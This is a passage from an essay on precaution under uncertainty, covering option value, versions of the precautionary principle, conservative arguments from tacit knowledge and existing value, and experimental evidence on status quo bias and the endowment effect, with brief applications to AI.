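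The mathematics becomes harder when people choose how far to go, not just whether to go. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that in some models the prospect of better information can justify either more or fewer precautions today, depending on attitudes to risk. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the case for flexibility holds much more widely than such results suggest, and that the true exceptions are rather special. They also point out that doing more is sometimes the flexible choice. If what a firm builds this year limits how much it can use next year, a larger plant leaves it more freedom.

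Economists know little about how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified saving more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Option value seemed large in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, where the chance to spend another year learning about the project was worth more than 75 per cent of what respondents would pay for the clean-up itself. Such a small survey cannot establish the size of the effect elsewhere.

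The survey suggests that ordinary people sometimes take learning into account without having studied economics. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found the same in the laboratory, where people who expected more information made less irreversible choices, as Henry's result implies they should. An observer who ignored the value of information might think such people were turning down good bets out of status quo bias. But a person waiting for information need not prefer existing arrangements. The decision-maker in the example expects to take the step eight times out of ten. One way to distinguish her from someone with a bias is to ask what she is waiting to learn and whether good news would change her mind.

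### The precautionary principle

The calculations so far all use probabilities, which people may not have for a new technology. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts weak forms of the principle and rejects strong ones.

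The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein calls this a truism, but a useful one. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is really a problem. That standard would also rule out buying a smoke alarm before being sure of a fire.

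Strong forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 declared that the proponent of a risky activity, rather than the public, should bear that burden. The president of Friends of the Earth went further in testimony to the US Senate, calling for a halt to such activities until scientists could show that they would not cause damage. The lawyer Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein cites, distinguishes rules that only permit regulation from those that require a margin of safety, the best available technology or an outright ban.

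Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that demands long trials before it approves a medicine protects patients from bad drugs, but it also lets some people die whom a good drug would have saved. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water could push up the price until families dig their own wells, which may contain more arsenic than the public supply did. In each case, acting and not acting both carry a possible serious harm that nobody can rule out.

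Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people feel guided by the strong form even if it gives no guidance. Loss aversion makes people notice what a new technology might take away and overlook what it might provide. They also tend to believe that nature is benign, to dwell on dangers that come easily to mind, and to think about how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is. Attributing caution to bias is therefore reasonable for some people who use the strong form, but the same argument doesn't apply to someone who reasons as in the first example, because she included the immediate gain she would lose by waiting.

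Sachs (2011) defends the strong form by arguing that it offers practical guidance for reforming the American law on toxic chemicals, which he thinks protects people too little. This seems right within limits. A regulator can require a company to provide evidence about its own product without deciding what the principle requires of everyone else. But the regulator still needs to know how much evidence is enough, and a standard that is too high will keep useful chemicals off the market, so Sunstein would still ask what people will use instead.

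### Narrower rules for the worst cases

The philosopher Neil Manson worried that any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe, if only by some strange and unlikely route. One response is to limit the precautionary principle to certain situations. Gardiner (2006) does this in *A Core Precautionary Principle* using the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule would be absurd if people followed it everywhere, because nobody would cross a road to meet a friend when the worst outcome is death.

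Gardiner, borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls, argues that people should use maximin only when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that only realistic outcomes count, which excludes Manson's far-fetched catastrophes. The decision-maker in the first example should not use maximin, because she knows the probabilities. A dying patient offered an experimental drug should not use maximin either, because she cares a great deal about what she might gain.

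These conditions make the rule more sensible but harder to use in a dispute, because people who disagree about a technology often disagree about whether its dangers are realistic and its benefits worth having, and therefore about whether the rule applies. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle matches our intuitions about precaution less well than he thinks. It finds a better match in a handful of practices from navigation, and doubts that anyone can rank such practices from weak to strong.

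Sunstein later proposed two rules of his own. In one, from *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), regulators facing an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. This rule applies the economists' argument to government, and it limits how much regulators should pay. In the first example, the chance to wait is worth 5, so a regulator should pay no more than 5 for it.

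His other rule, for catastrophes, calls for special precautions against the worst cases. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) bases it partly on the distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. Although Sunstein thinks psychology makes people overvalue some precautions, he also argues that they sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians delay when the costs of a precaution come now and the benefits come much later.

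Any rule about irreversible harm has to define what counts as irreversible. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. He suggests that people may mean either the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, or the loss of something unique. A collector who lets an old painting burn has lost something unique, even if she knew exactly what would happen and had nothing left to learn. Option value cannot explain why that loss matters, so an explanation has to draw on the view that valuable existing things deserve protection for their own sake.

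Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a form of caution that does not require irreversibility or learning. She thinks people can reasonably differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes, even if they agree on how likely and how bad those outcomes are. In the first example, acting now leads to a total of either 11 or −29. Its average value is −29 plus the possible improvement of 40 multiplied by its probability of 0.8, which gives 3. A cautious person might instead multiply the 40 by 0.8 squared, or 0.64, which gives −3.4, and so refuse the step even if they could never learn more about it. The same person would accept if the later gain were 16 instead of 10, whereas someone following maximin would refuse however large the gain.

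Unlike caution based on option value, this kind depends on a person's attitude to risk, but it involves no mistake about the facts. Buchak adds the moral claim that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume she gives bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. On this view, a government deciding for future generations should be very cautious. The obvious objection is that this applies the most cautious reasonable attitude to everybody, including people who would gladly have taken the risk.

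### Small chances of ruin

Repeating a gamble usually makes it safer. Buchak gives the example of choosing between a certain four dollars and a coin toss that pays ten dollars for heads and nothing for tails. A cautious person might take the four dollars if she could play only once, but she would toss the coin if she could play hundreds of times, because her winnings would almost certainly average close to five dollars a toss.

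When a gamble can ruin the player, repetition makes it more dangerous. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses all his money or a species becomes extinct. If each round carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin, the chance of surviving n rounds is 0.99 to the power of n. The chance of ruin is therefore about 10 per cent after ten rounds, 50 per cent after 69 and 99 per cent after 459. A smaller risk accumulates in the same way, but more slowly. At one in ten thousand, the figure Taleb and colleagues mention, the chance of ruin reaches 50 per cent after about 6,900 rounds.

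Some argue that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. Someone who accepts a risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next one, and repeated risks make ruin increasingly likely. Surviving so far does not show that the risks are safe, because everyone who has not yet been ruined has survived too, whatever risks they took. Uncertainty about scientific models also favours caution, because a wider range of possible outcomes includes more disasters. This reasoning does not depend on fear or any other feeling, so it would apply equally to agents that had none.

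Taleb and colleagues intend this only for harms that could spread through a whole system and destroy it. For other harms, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would allow nuclear power in small quantities, because even a bad accident would be local. But they would severely restrict GM crops, because modified plants can breed with wild ones and nobody could then separate them.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the risk staying the same in every round. If people learn enough after each round to halve the risk of the next, a risk that starts at 1 per cent adds up to just under 2 per cent, however long they continue. A 1 per cent risk taken only once remains 1 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest against a long series of gambles from which nobody learns. It also gives people a reason to space out the rounds if the extra time would make the next one safer.

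Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts for ever, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But if every chance of ruin is infinitely bad, people have no reason to prefer a 1 per cent chance to a 50 per cent chance. Taleb and colleagues say that possible gains are necessarily finite, but if a harm is infinite because it lasts for ever, a permanent gain, such as the eradication of a disease, should be infinite too. It would be better to treat ruin as an extremely large but finite loss, or to choose whichever course has the lowest total chance of ruin.

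Adopting a new technology, even a risky one, might minimise the total chance of ruin. Suppose humanity already runs a 0.1 per cent risk of ruin each year from other causes, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. A new technology carries a single 1 per cent risk of ruin, but if it works it will halve the yearly risk from everything else. With the technology, the total risk over the century, including the added 1 per cent, is about 5.8 per cent. A person who cared only about avoiding ruin would accept the technology, though she might first ask whether a short delay could reduce the 1 per cent.

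The argument also applies only to technologies that carry some real chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues think GM crops do, mainly because modified genes can spread widely and farmers plant the same few crops over huge areas. But a gene can spread across the world without doing much harm, and the research that Blancke and colleagues relied on had found no specific danger. Taleb and colleagues would reply that such research cannot exclude a rare disaster that has not happened yet. That is true, but it is equally true of many harmless things, so anyone who wants to restrict GM crops on these grounds still needs to explain how they could lead to ruin.

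## The case for keeping what already works and is valued

Option value gives people a reason to wait only while they have something left to learn. Conservatives have two other reasons for keeping what already exists. One is that long-standing practices may embody knowledge that nobody can state, so people who replace them may lose that knowledge without realizing it. The other is that existing things of value may be worth preserving even when we know we could replace them with something better.

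### Knowledge that nobody can state

Edmund Burke wrote *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) while revolutionaries were trying to rebuild French society from abstract principles. Harries (2003) notes that they even introduced a new calendar. Burke argued that each person has only a small private stock of reason, and that people do better to draw on what nations have built up over the ages. He accepted that some change is necessary, because a state with no means of changing has no means of preserving itself, but he wanted people to repair the old structure rather than design a new one.

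Burke's argument is mostly about knowledge. Podcast notes from the University of Oxford (2021) point out that conservatives also value justice and freedom, but ask how anyone can get from these abstract ideas to the right policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*, conservatives rely on experience and accuse liberals and socialists of exaggerating the power of theory.

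In 1929 the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer tells him to find out what it is for, after which he may get permission to destroy it. Under this rule the fence can still be removed, since the reason for it may turn out to be a bad one, but the reformer can't treat his own ignorance of a reason as evidence that there is none.

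Chesterton assumed that somebody once knew what the fence was for. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks many useful practices never had an inventor who understood them. University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces his best-known example, the preparation of manioc, a starchy root also called cassava. Bitter varieties release cyanide when people eat them. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

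Suppose a Tukanoan mother tests which steps in preparing bitter manioc she really needs. She finds that boiling alone reduces the bitterness and prevents vomiting, so she drops the other steps and has more time for her children. Years later, her family develops chronic cyanide poisoning, which can paralyse the legs. She could hardly have foreseen this, because she had probably never seen a case. Henrich calls such practices causally opaque, because the people who follow them can't easily tell what each step does. He thinks they arise because people copy their healthier and more successful neighbours, so useful steps accumulate without anybody understanding them.

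A law firm that hands its junior work to AI might be in the same position as the mother. It saves money at once, and the contracts look fine. But if young lawyers also learned judgement by drafting dull contracts, the firm will find this out only when it runs short of good senior lawyers, perhaps ten years later.

The manioc example is less secure than its fame suggests. *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures* raises the possibility that Tukanoans have evolved to clear cyanide from their bodies more effectively, in which case their cooking may explain less of how they avoid poisoning. Even if Henrich is right about manioc, copying successful neighbours favours practices that help people survive and have children, and these may be neither just nor pleasant. Copying also takes many generations and many communities to sort good practices from bad ones. A modern school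 system has had neither, so its survival is much weaker evidence that it works.

The Notre Dame essay also cites John Stuart Mill, who thought that people who follow a practice without knowing the reason for it hold a "dead dogma". They will also find it hard to notice when the practice has stopped working. Henrich's account of the Naskapi hunters of Labrador is a partial answer. The hunters chose where to look for caribou by reading the cracks in a heated shoulder bone. The cracks were probably close to random, which may have stopped the hunters from returning to places the caribou had learned to avoid. If the hunters had understood this, they might have trusted their own hunches instead and caught less.

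### A model of blind change

In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher devised a model that puts numbers on the danger of changing a complicated system at random. Suppose an organism has n traits, each with a best value. We can picture it as a point in a space of n dimensions, at a distance z from the spot where every trait is at its best. A mutation moves it a distance r in a random direction, and helps if the organism ends up closer to that spot. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give his result for large n. The chance that the mutation helps is

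1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below x.

The formula follows from geometry. Let c be the part of the step that points towards the best spot. The step changes the squared distance to that spot from z² to z² − 2zc + r², so it helps only if c is greater than r²/2z. For a random step, c averages zero and has a standard deviation of r/√n, because the movement is spread over n traits. For the step to help, c must therefore exceed its average by more than r√n/2z standard deviations.

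With 100 traits, a random step of 2 per cent of the distance to the best spot has a 46 per cent chance of helping. The chance falls to 16 per cent for a step of 20 per cent, and to about 2 per cent for a step of 40 per cent. With 400 traits, even a step of 20 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019) report in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* that the disadvantage of having more traits shrinks if each mutation affects only some of them. If societies are at all similar, it is safer to introduce a technology where its effects will stay in one place.

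The philosopher David Stove made a similar argument without mathematics in *The Columbus Argument*, published in Commentary. He argued that people must have proposed at least as many bad innovations as good ones, in reply to admirers of innovation who like to recall that everyone laughed at Columbus. He reasoned that someone who doesn't understand television sets will almost certainly make one worse by trying to mend it, and nobody understands a society as well as a repairman understands a television. Stove put the odds against improving one at billions to one.

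That is far too pessimistic, because innovators don't choose at random. In the example with 100 traits, a step of 40 per cent helps as long as c is more than a fifth of r. Random steps rarely meet this condition, but a designer could aim 75 degrees away from the right direction and still do some good. Even a little understanding therefore helps a great deal. The conservative can answer that the Tukanoan mother didn't act at random either. She improved the taste and saved time, which she could observe, but she also did harm that she couldn't see. A company that trains an AI system to keep its users engaged could make the same kind of mistake.

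Societies may also be far from the best they could be. *Fisher's Model*, from the University of Texas, explains that a random change is more likely to help a poorly adapted organism than a well-adapted one. If a step has a 2 per cent chance of helping an organism, the same step has a 16 per cent chance of helping one twice as far from the optimum. People who live with famine or under a tyrant therefore have less to fear from large changes than people whose institutions work well.

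When the environment changes, a practice that was close to the best available may no longer be. For generations, teachers set essays as homework because pupils had to think to write them. Pupils can now have a chatbot write the essay, so a school that keeps setting essays as homework can no longer rely on them to make pupils think.

The formula gives the chance that a change helps but not how much it helps. Tiny steps are fairly safe but achieve little, and Hwang and colleagues note that biologists now attribute most adaptation to mutations of intermediate size. Similarly, in the example with 100 traits, people who could try random changes and reverse the harmful ones at no loss would progress fastest with steps of about 12 per cent of the distance, although only about 27 per cent of these would help. If they couldn't reverse anything, random steps of any size would on average take them further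 away. The model therefore supports caution about changes that are large, poorly understood and hard to reverse, but gives much less reason to avoid bold experiments that people can abandon.

### Loyalty to what exists

Michael Oakeshott's essay "On Being Conservative" (1956) connects the argument about knowledge to one about value. He thought that every innovation brings a loss that is certain and a gain that is only possible, so the innovator has to make the case for it. He preferred changes that repair a particular defect and happen slowly enough for people to see the results. But he thought conservatives are cautious mainly because they enjoy what they have, such as an old friend or a familiar tool, and don't keep asking whether a better one is available. He admitted that people who find little to enjoy in the present will feel little of this caution.

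Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defined this attitude more exactly as a bias towards valuable things that already exist. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate it with Michelangelo's David. If Michelangelo could have destroyed the finished statue and used its rare material to make an even more beautiful Eve, Cohen would have told him not to, because David matters as a particular thing and not only for its beauty. Cohen also recognised that people value things for their personal connection to them, as a bride may keep a wedding dress she will never wear again.

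Cohen's bias can give way if the replacement is good enough. In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, Bader (2013) treats the bias as extra value that a thing has because it exists. If a statue is worth 100 and its existence adds 20, we should replace it only with something worth more than 120. But Bader points out that if we replace it with a statue worth 110, the new one also gains 20 once it exists, which makes it worth 130, more than the 120 we lost. We should therefore reject the exchange beforehand but be glad of it afterwards. Bader thinks Cohen would do better to say that existing things have a status we must respect than to give them extra points. That seems right, since a parent who refuses to exchange her child for a more gifted one isn't adding up points.

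Cohen's critics can explain many of his examples in other ways. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants the best overall result can count David's history as part of its value. The new Eve would have no such history, so destroying David might not be an improvement. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, emphasises that people become attached to things in their lives and are hurt by losing them. If attachment is the whole explanation, the reason to keep something lasts only as long as somebody is attached to it. Children who have only had AI tutors may not miss human teachers, in which case attachment would give nobody a reason to bring the teachers back.

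### Is this just status quo bias?

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that preferring something because it is the status quo can be fully rational. He calls this preference status quo bias but, unlike most people who use the term, doesn't assume it is a mistake. He opens with the Coca-Cola Company's decision in 1985 to replace its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings. Customers were angry at losing the old drink, and the company brought it back.

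Nebel first considers the view of some economists that a preference can be irrational only if it is ill-informed or arbitrary. Experimenters have found a preference for the status quo even among people who seemed to have all the relevant facts, so a lack of information can't be all that is wrong with it. Critics can call the preference arbitrary only if nothing about the existing option counts in its favour, and Cohen holds that something often does. Bostrom and Ord ask opponents of raising human intelligence why the present level should be better than a higher or lower one. On Cohen's view, the opponents can reply that a change in either direction would damage existing ways of life that are worth keeping. Nebel considers this only a partial defence, because the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the loss.

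Cohen's principle doesn't justify every attachment to the familiar. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, with no accidents and no expense. Driving on the left isn't valuable in itself, so Parliament would have no reason to keep it. Nebel also doubts that the original Coke was valuable in itself, though he allows that some people might see it as part of their culture. We can examine caution about AI in the same way. Someone who wants to keep human teachers should be able to say what is good about having them, beyond the fact that we always have.

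Nebel's defence depends on Cohen's principle, which he finds plausible but doesn't try to prove. His most persuasive example is the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later receives ten more. Hardly anyone thinks the new children make up for the dead ones, however delightful they are. A sceptic will say this is because Job loved his children, and that nobody loves an institution or a species in the same way. But many people seem to care about humanity in something like this way. If someone proposed to replace us with machines that would lead better lives, many of us would object even if we believed this.

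Cohen applied the principle to human nature. He wrote that he wouldn't want to remove all our bad traits, even envy, partly because they are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues reply that the principle also supports some new technologies. A drug that stops an old man from losing his memory conserves something valuable, and so would a technology that saved the species from extinction. A follower of Cohen could therefore welcome AI that finds such a drug while opposing AI that makes people unnecessary.

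### Unjust arrangements

One objection to keeping what exists and is valued is that this principle would have protected slavery, which slave owners valued. Cohen held that justice always overrides the bias towards what exists. Nebel adds that the principle protects only things that are actually valuable, so it gives no reason to preserve an injustice.

These answers deal with slavery, but in many cases the same institution is both valuable and unjust. A profession may have admirable traditions and also charge fees that poor people can't pay. If AI could give medical advice to a village that has never had a doctor, the villagers would gain little from a policy that protected the role of doctors in the city. Oakeshott's remark about people with little to enjoy applies to them. People who defend present arrangements tend to be those who benefit from them, so a conservative should check how everyone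 else fares.

Bader's harder question is whether existing evils deserve extra hostility if existing goods deserve extra loyalty. Suppose an evil of −10 counts as −15 because it exists. Replacing it with an evil of −12 then looks like an improvement. But once the new evil exists, it counts as −17, so we should replace it with one of −14, and so on until life is unbearable. A follower of Cohen can avoid this by giving special treatment only to good things, but Bader asks why good and bad things should be treated differently.

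### Conservatism and AI

Some plans for aligning AI with human values assume that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough, so a very capable system could work out what they would conclude and act on it. A conservative alternative assumes that people will keep disagreeing. It would have AI systems respect the customs and boundaries that let families, religions and countries live differently side by side, much as parents hope their grown-up children will respect the rules of the house.

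Critics of this conservative approach doubt that customs would survive advanced AI even if every system respected them, because communities that refused to adapt would become poorer than their competitors and lose influence. Customs might last if such AI never arrived, if it arrived slowly under careful regulation, or if a single power enforced them everywhere, which few conservatives would like. Defenders largely accept that the present course would preserve very little. They conclude that companies should not be trying to build this kind of AI, though they don't want to freeze society forever. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can slow AI down.

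Cohen's principle concerns things that exist now, and Henrich's argument relies only on practices that people still follow. Other critics' objection that conservatism is nostalgia for a past that never existed may be true of some conservatives, but it doesn't apply to Cohen's principle or Henrich's argument.

Very rapid change may also make it harder for people to cooperate. Suppose two AI companies share their safety findings, which is worth 3 a year to each. If one stops sharing, it gets 5 that year because its rival is still sharing, but after that trust is gone and each gets only 1 a year. Let p be the chance each year that the arrangement will still make sense the next year. Sharing is then worth 3/(1 − p) on average, and cheating is worth 5 + p/(1 − p), so sharing is worth more only when p is above a half. If p is 0.9, sharing is worth 30 and cheating 14. If technology changes so fast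 that p falls to 0.4, sharing is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so an entirely selfish company will cheat.

Most inventions don't upset cooperation in this way. Container ships made trade cheaper in ways merchants already understood. Cars had stranger effects, since they let young couples get away from watchful neighbours and so helped change sexual customs. Advanced AI could affect so many parts of life at once that people would no longer know which agreements were worth keeping.

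But the same calculation explains how a cartel keeps its prices high, and few people would mind if a new technology broke one up. Sudden change can also lead rivals to restrain themselves. Nuclear weapons transformed relations between the great powers within a few years, and fear of retaliation has since helped prevent all-out war between them, though they may also have been lucky.

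## Evidence on whether people have an evolved aversion to new technology

People have an evolved aversion to new technology only if they generally prefer old things to new ones and inherited this preference rather than learning it. Experiments provide fair evidence that people have the preference, although much of it may be sensible. There is little evidence that they inherited it, and most of that comes from experiments with mugs, biscuits and pieces of fruit rather than new technology.

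### Technology older than oneself

The most direct test of the first condition comes from Smiley and Fisher's *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (2022), which reports four studies with 2,454 adults. In the first, about 400 people read about aerogel, a porous and extremely light material that few of them knew. Half read that it dated from 15 years before their own birth, and half that it dated from 15 years after, so someone born in 1980 saw either 1965 or 1995. Everyone then rated aerogel's effect on society from −3 to 3, and those given the earlier date rated it higher.

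The difference was a quarter of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who thought aerogel was older would give the higher rating roughly 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. Both groups thought well of aerogel. Wu (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, and her figures imply that 40-year-olds gave an average rating of about 1.1 if they thought aerogel was older and 0.8 if they thought it was newer. Those who thought it was newer liked it slightly less, but they were hardly averse to it.

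Wu also repeated the experiment with 396 people and found no reliable difference. Her estimate was 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.30, which includes both zero and the original result. An experiment of this size would miss a true effect of 0.25 about three times in ten, so she has not refuted Smiley and Fisher. But the two experiments average about 0.17, and if the effect is real, it is probably smaller than first reported.

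Everyone read about the same material, so differences in the technology itself can't explain the result. But the date may have given people useful information. People have had thirty more years to discover dangers in a material from 1965 than in one from 1995, so a careful person might think slightly better of the older one. If that were the whole explanation, older participants should have liked aerogel more, because they read earlier dates. Wu found no such relation, though other differences between older and younger people may have hidden it.

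Fisher told Nautilus, in *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?* (2022), that the other three studies covered more than 60 real technologies, and that people were more sceptical of a technology the later in their lives it had appeared. The strength of this pattern varied with how much people relied on the status quo in other decisions. Smiley and Fisher's explanation is that people accept whatever was there before them as part of how the world works, and see later arrivals as a threat to it. Feifer, in *This One Question Predicts How You Feel About New Technology*, quotes their advice to innovators to tie new inventions to products people already know.

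But people who remember life before the smartphone can compare it with life since, which people who grew up with smartphones can't do. Fisher raises this possibility for single technologies but thinks the pattern across many of them counts against it. That doesn't follow, because older people have the same advantage with television, social media and everything else that arrived during their lives. Fisher himself was a worse judge of television as a child, when he had never known life without it. He took it for granted then, but now that he has children he would gladly trade the hours he spent watching it for the ability to play the piano.

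The pattern also doesn't look like an aversion to technology as such, because people with that aversion would probably also dislike some technology invented before they were born. For a 60-year-old in the first study, even the "new" aerogel was 45 years old. If people inherit anything, it is probably a habit of treating the world they grew up in as normal. Children who grow up with advanced AI would then accept it as calmly as their parents accept television, whether or not it is dangerous.

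### Staying with the current option

A larger body of research deals with status quo bias in general. In 1988 William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people to make a series of hypothetical decisions. In one, a highway commission divides its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Some people saw four possible splits. Others saw the same four and learned that one was the current split, which made them more likely to choose it.

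Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. In the first group, the odds that someone would pick a given split were at least about 2.5 times as high when it was the current one as when it was an alternative. Odds 2.5 times as high would raise an option from 25 per cent of choices to about 45. They also found the bias in questions about investments and job offers, but little or none in a question about the colour of a new car, where the buyer could switch just by telling the dealer and would be sure to get the colour she wanted.

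Samuelson and Zeckhauser assigned the current option at random, so participants could not have favoured it because they had earlier chosen it to suit their tastes. They also tried to exclude the expense and effort of switching. But participants may still have supposed that a commission had some reason for spending 70 per cent of its budget on car safety, and someone who knows nothing else about road safety might sensibly leave the budget as it is. In the question about jobs, participants might have thought about finding a house and making new friends, even if the question didn't mention them. The car buyer had no such reasons to stay with the first colour. She also didn't yet own the car and probably had firm tastes in colour, so Xiao and colleagues could not tell which of these differences removed the bias.

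The Californian electricity survey, in which most customers preferred the service they already had, asked about a real service that people knew well. But nobody had randomly assigned customers to more or less reliable service. A family used to power cuts may already own lamps and a generator, so a reliable supply would be worth less to them than to other customers. Others may have moved away because they couldn't bear the cuts. Such differences could explain part of the preference, but probably not all of it, because customers who already had the reliable service were ten times as likely to choose it as those who didn't.

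Xiao and colleagues describe a similar case in car insurance. In Pennsylvania, drivers started with a full right to sue and could give up part of it for a lower premium, and 75 per cent kept the full right. In New Jersey, drivers started with a limited right and could pay more for the full one, and only 20 per cent did so. People in neighbouring states probably do not differ that much in how they value the right to sue. Some drivers may have taken the standard policy as expert advice, and others may never have read the form, but many were probably paying for a full right they would not have chosen, or going without one they would have chosen.

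Other cases are less clearly mistakes. When a mine displaced a small German town, the authorities offered to build a new town and showed the residents several plans. The residents chose one much like the old town, whose layout had developed over centuries. Samuelson and Zeckhauser treated this as status quo bias, because a modern planner could have designed something more efficient. Cohen would have said the residents were trying to keep part of something they valued. To decide between these interpretations, we would have to ask the residents what they liked about their old streets, and whether they still liked the new ones ten years later.

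### Monkeys that won't trade

None of these experiments show whether people inherit the bias. To find out, some researchers have studied the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. The students who kept their mugs or their chocolate showed this effect, which psychologists usually attribute to loss aversion. If distantly related animals show it too, we may have inherited it from an ancestor we share with them.

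Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos (2008), in *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, tested five capuchins that had learned to exchange metal tokens for food. They found a kind of fruit and a kind of cereal that each monkey bought about equally often. Then they gave the monkeys one of these foods instead of tokens and offered to swap it for the other. A monkey with no bias should trade about half the time. The monkeys traded 1.7 per cent of the fruit they were given and 15 per cent of the cereal.

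The monkeys gave up more than 80 per cent of their food for a marshmallow treat they liked much better, so they understood that they could trade it. The effort of trading did not explain their reluctance either. A single oat was enough to get a monkey to hand over a token, but adding an oat to each offer hardly changed the results. To check whether the monkeys were impatient, the researchers gave them almonds in the shell and offered to swap them for shelled ones, which take less time to eat. Four of the five monkeys traded almost none of their almonds, and the fifth traded every one.

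In earlier work with the same colony, the monkeys also seemed averse to losses. One trader showed one piece of apple and half the time added a second, while another showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both traders gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys preferred the first trader. Since capuchins and humans last shared an ancestor more than 30 million years ago, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest the bias may be at least that old.

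Five monkeys from one laboratory are limited evidence for a claim about 30 million years of evolution. *Nonhuman gamblers*, a review of this research, points out that capuchins and humans might instead have developed similar biases independently. The two species also don't share every bias. In four experiments reported in *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects*, the monkeys learned which foods were expensive but did not come to like them more. Two rhesus monkeys in *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses* gambled eagerly to avoid losses, much as people do, but were neutral or slightly cautious about gains. Several earlier studies had found that rhesus monkeys gambled eagerly for gains.

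The results for apes are just as mixed. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, report that chimpanzees held on to food but not to toys, and that orangutans did not hold on even to food. In another experiment, chimpanzees kept tools only when they could use them immediately to get food. Holding on may be sensible for an animal that cannot enforce a trade, since a chimpanzee that gives up one piece of food for another may end up with neither.

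### Hunter-gatherers and gifts

Apicella and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people outside industrial societies show the endowment effect. They studied 91 adults among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania who share food almost equally and own little more than they can carry. Some Hadza camps are near a village on the safari route. In 1995, about one car of tourists a week came to that area in the high season, and by 2010 there were 10 to 20. The Hadza there sell bows to the visitors and buy food in the village, while those across the lake rarely see a tourist.

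Each person received one of two kinds of biscuit, and later one of two lighters, and could swap it for the other. People in the isolated camps traded 53 per cent of the time, about what we would expect if they had no bias, while those near the village traded only 25 per cent. It seems unlikely that the gap arose because possessive people moved towards the shops. Apicella and colleagues found that under 4 per cent of friendships and family ties among the camps linked people on opposite sides of the lake. Among the remote camps, those further from the village also traded no more often than those nearer to it.

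If the Hadza are a fair model of our ancestors, early humans probably didn't show the endowment effect. Apicella and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile this with the capuchin results. Learning to trade in the laboratory may have given the monkeys the bias, as contact with the market may have given it to the Hadza near the village. This is hard to test, because a monkey has to learn to trade before anyone can offer it a swap. Alternatively, people may have inherited an ancient bias that a culture of sharing can suppress.

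A third explanation is that Western students may keep a mug because it seems rude to exchange a present from their professor. Baratgin, Godin and Jamet (2022), in *How the Custom Suppresses the Endowment Effect*, tested this with the Kanak people of New Caledonia, who know French customs well but have their own tradition in which a gift begins an exchange. When a French experimenter ran the test in French, Kanak participants kept what they had received, as French people do. When a Kanak experimenter ran it in their own language, about half of them traded. An inherited attachment to possessions should not disappear because the experimenter and the language are different.

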